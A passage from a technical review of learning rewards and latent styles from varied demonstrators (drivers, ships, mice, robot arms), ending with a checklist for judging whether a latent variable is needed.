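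Yet a latent can identify a driver reliably and still be of little use for predicting what they do next. Giving a prediction model information about the driver reduced its error at five seconds by only about 0.8%, and the representation that was best at recognising drivers made predictions 0.2% worse. Likelihoods improved more consistently, which suggests that knowing the driver helps a model estimate the range of likely actions more than it helps pick a single one. Even so, likelihood rose for only 55% of new drivers.

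Another option is to define driving styles by measurable behavior. *HAD-Gen* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) sorts drivers into aggressive, normal and cautious groups by how much of the time they drove at risky distances and closing speeds, then learns one reward per group. These groups are easier to interpret than a latent variable, but they may partly reflect traffic, because a crowded road forces cautious drivers to leave short gaps too.

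### When the missing information is in the past

*When Context Is Not Enough* (2025) argues that spacing and speed do not fully explain how drivers follow the car in front, because hidden intentions, perception errors and memory also matter. It models the remaining variation as random but correlated over time, so a driver who brakes harder than expected will probably keep doing so for a while.

The Arctic data also suggest that a ship's recent history helps predict its next move. A recurrent network with memory of the voyage so far, but no reward or latent variable for each ship, gave the actual move a typical probability of 44%, compared with 28% for behavioural cloning without memory. Part of this gain probably comes from the ship's existing direction of travel, which the 20 features leave out.

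PRISM, which lets the intention change at each step, shows the largest gains from using several rewards. In Sheng and colleagues' mouse recordings, the typical probability assigned to the actual move rose from 42% with one intention to 52% with three. For human-operated robot arms, it rose from 8% with one to 44% with six. The mice plausibly had a hidden intention, because they could collect water at most once every 90 seconds and their position in the maze does not show how recently they drank.

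These gains are still hard to interpret. The model with one intention does not use history, so adding intentions also adds memory. PRISM's access to the current action may also inflate the likelihood. A fair control would give a single-reward model the same history, without the current action, and compare its predictions with PRISM's.

Real robots can also learn several styles when people demonstrate them on purpose. In the 2020 study that introduced MSRD, Chen and colleagues gave a table-tennis robot three demonstrations of each of three strategies. After 30 minutes of training per strategy, the robot could perform all three and hit 83% of the balls. But the researchers chose and labelled the strategies, so this experiment has the same limitation as the simulated benchmarks.

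### How to decide whether a latent is needed

*Does Latent Context Help?* proposes a check that can begin before anyone trains a latent model:

1. Measure how much the demonstrators differ, separately for each kind of behaviour.
2. Measure the differences again after accounting for observed circumstances, such as route and weather.
3. If little difference remains, use a flexible shared reward. If much remains, a latent is worth trying.
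4. After training a latent model, compare it with the same model without the latent. Check also whether the latent affects the reward and whether it contains anything beyond the observed features.

The second step needs data in which several people face the same circumstances. If each driver uses a different road, no calculation can separate the driver's effect from the road's. The differences that remain must also involve something the model can choose. In the Arctic study, the model could not choose speed.

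It would also be sensible to add artificial styles to the data first and check that the model can find them. If it can't, as in the Arctic study, its failure to find styles in the real data is only weak evidence that people's preferences are alike.
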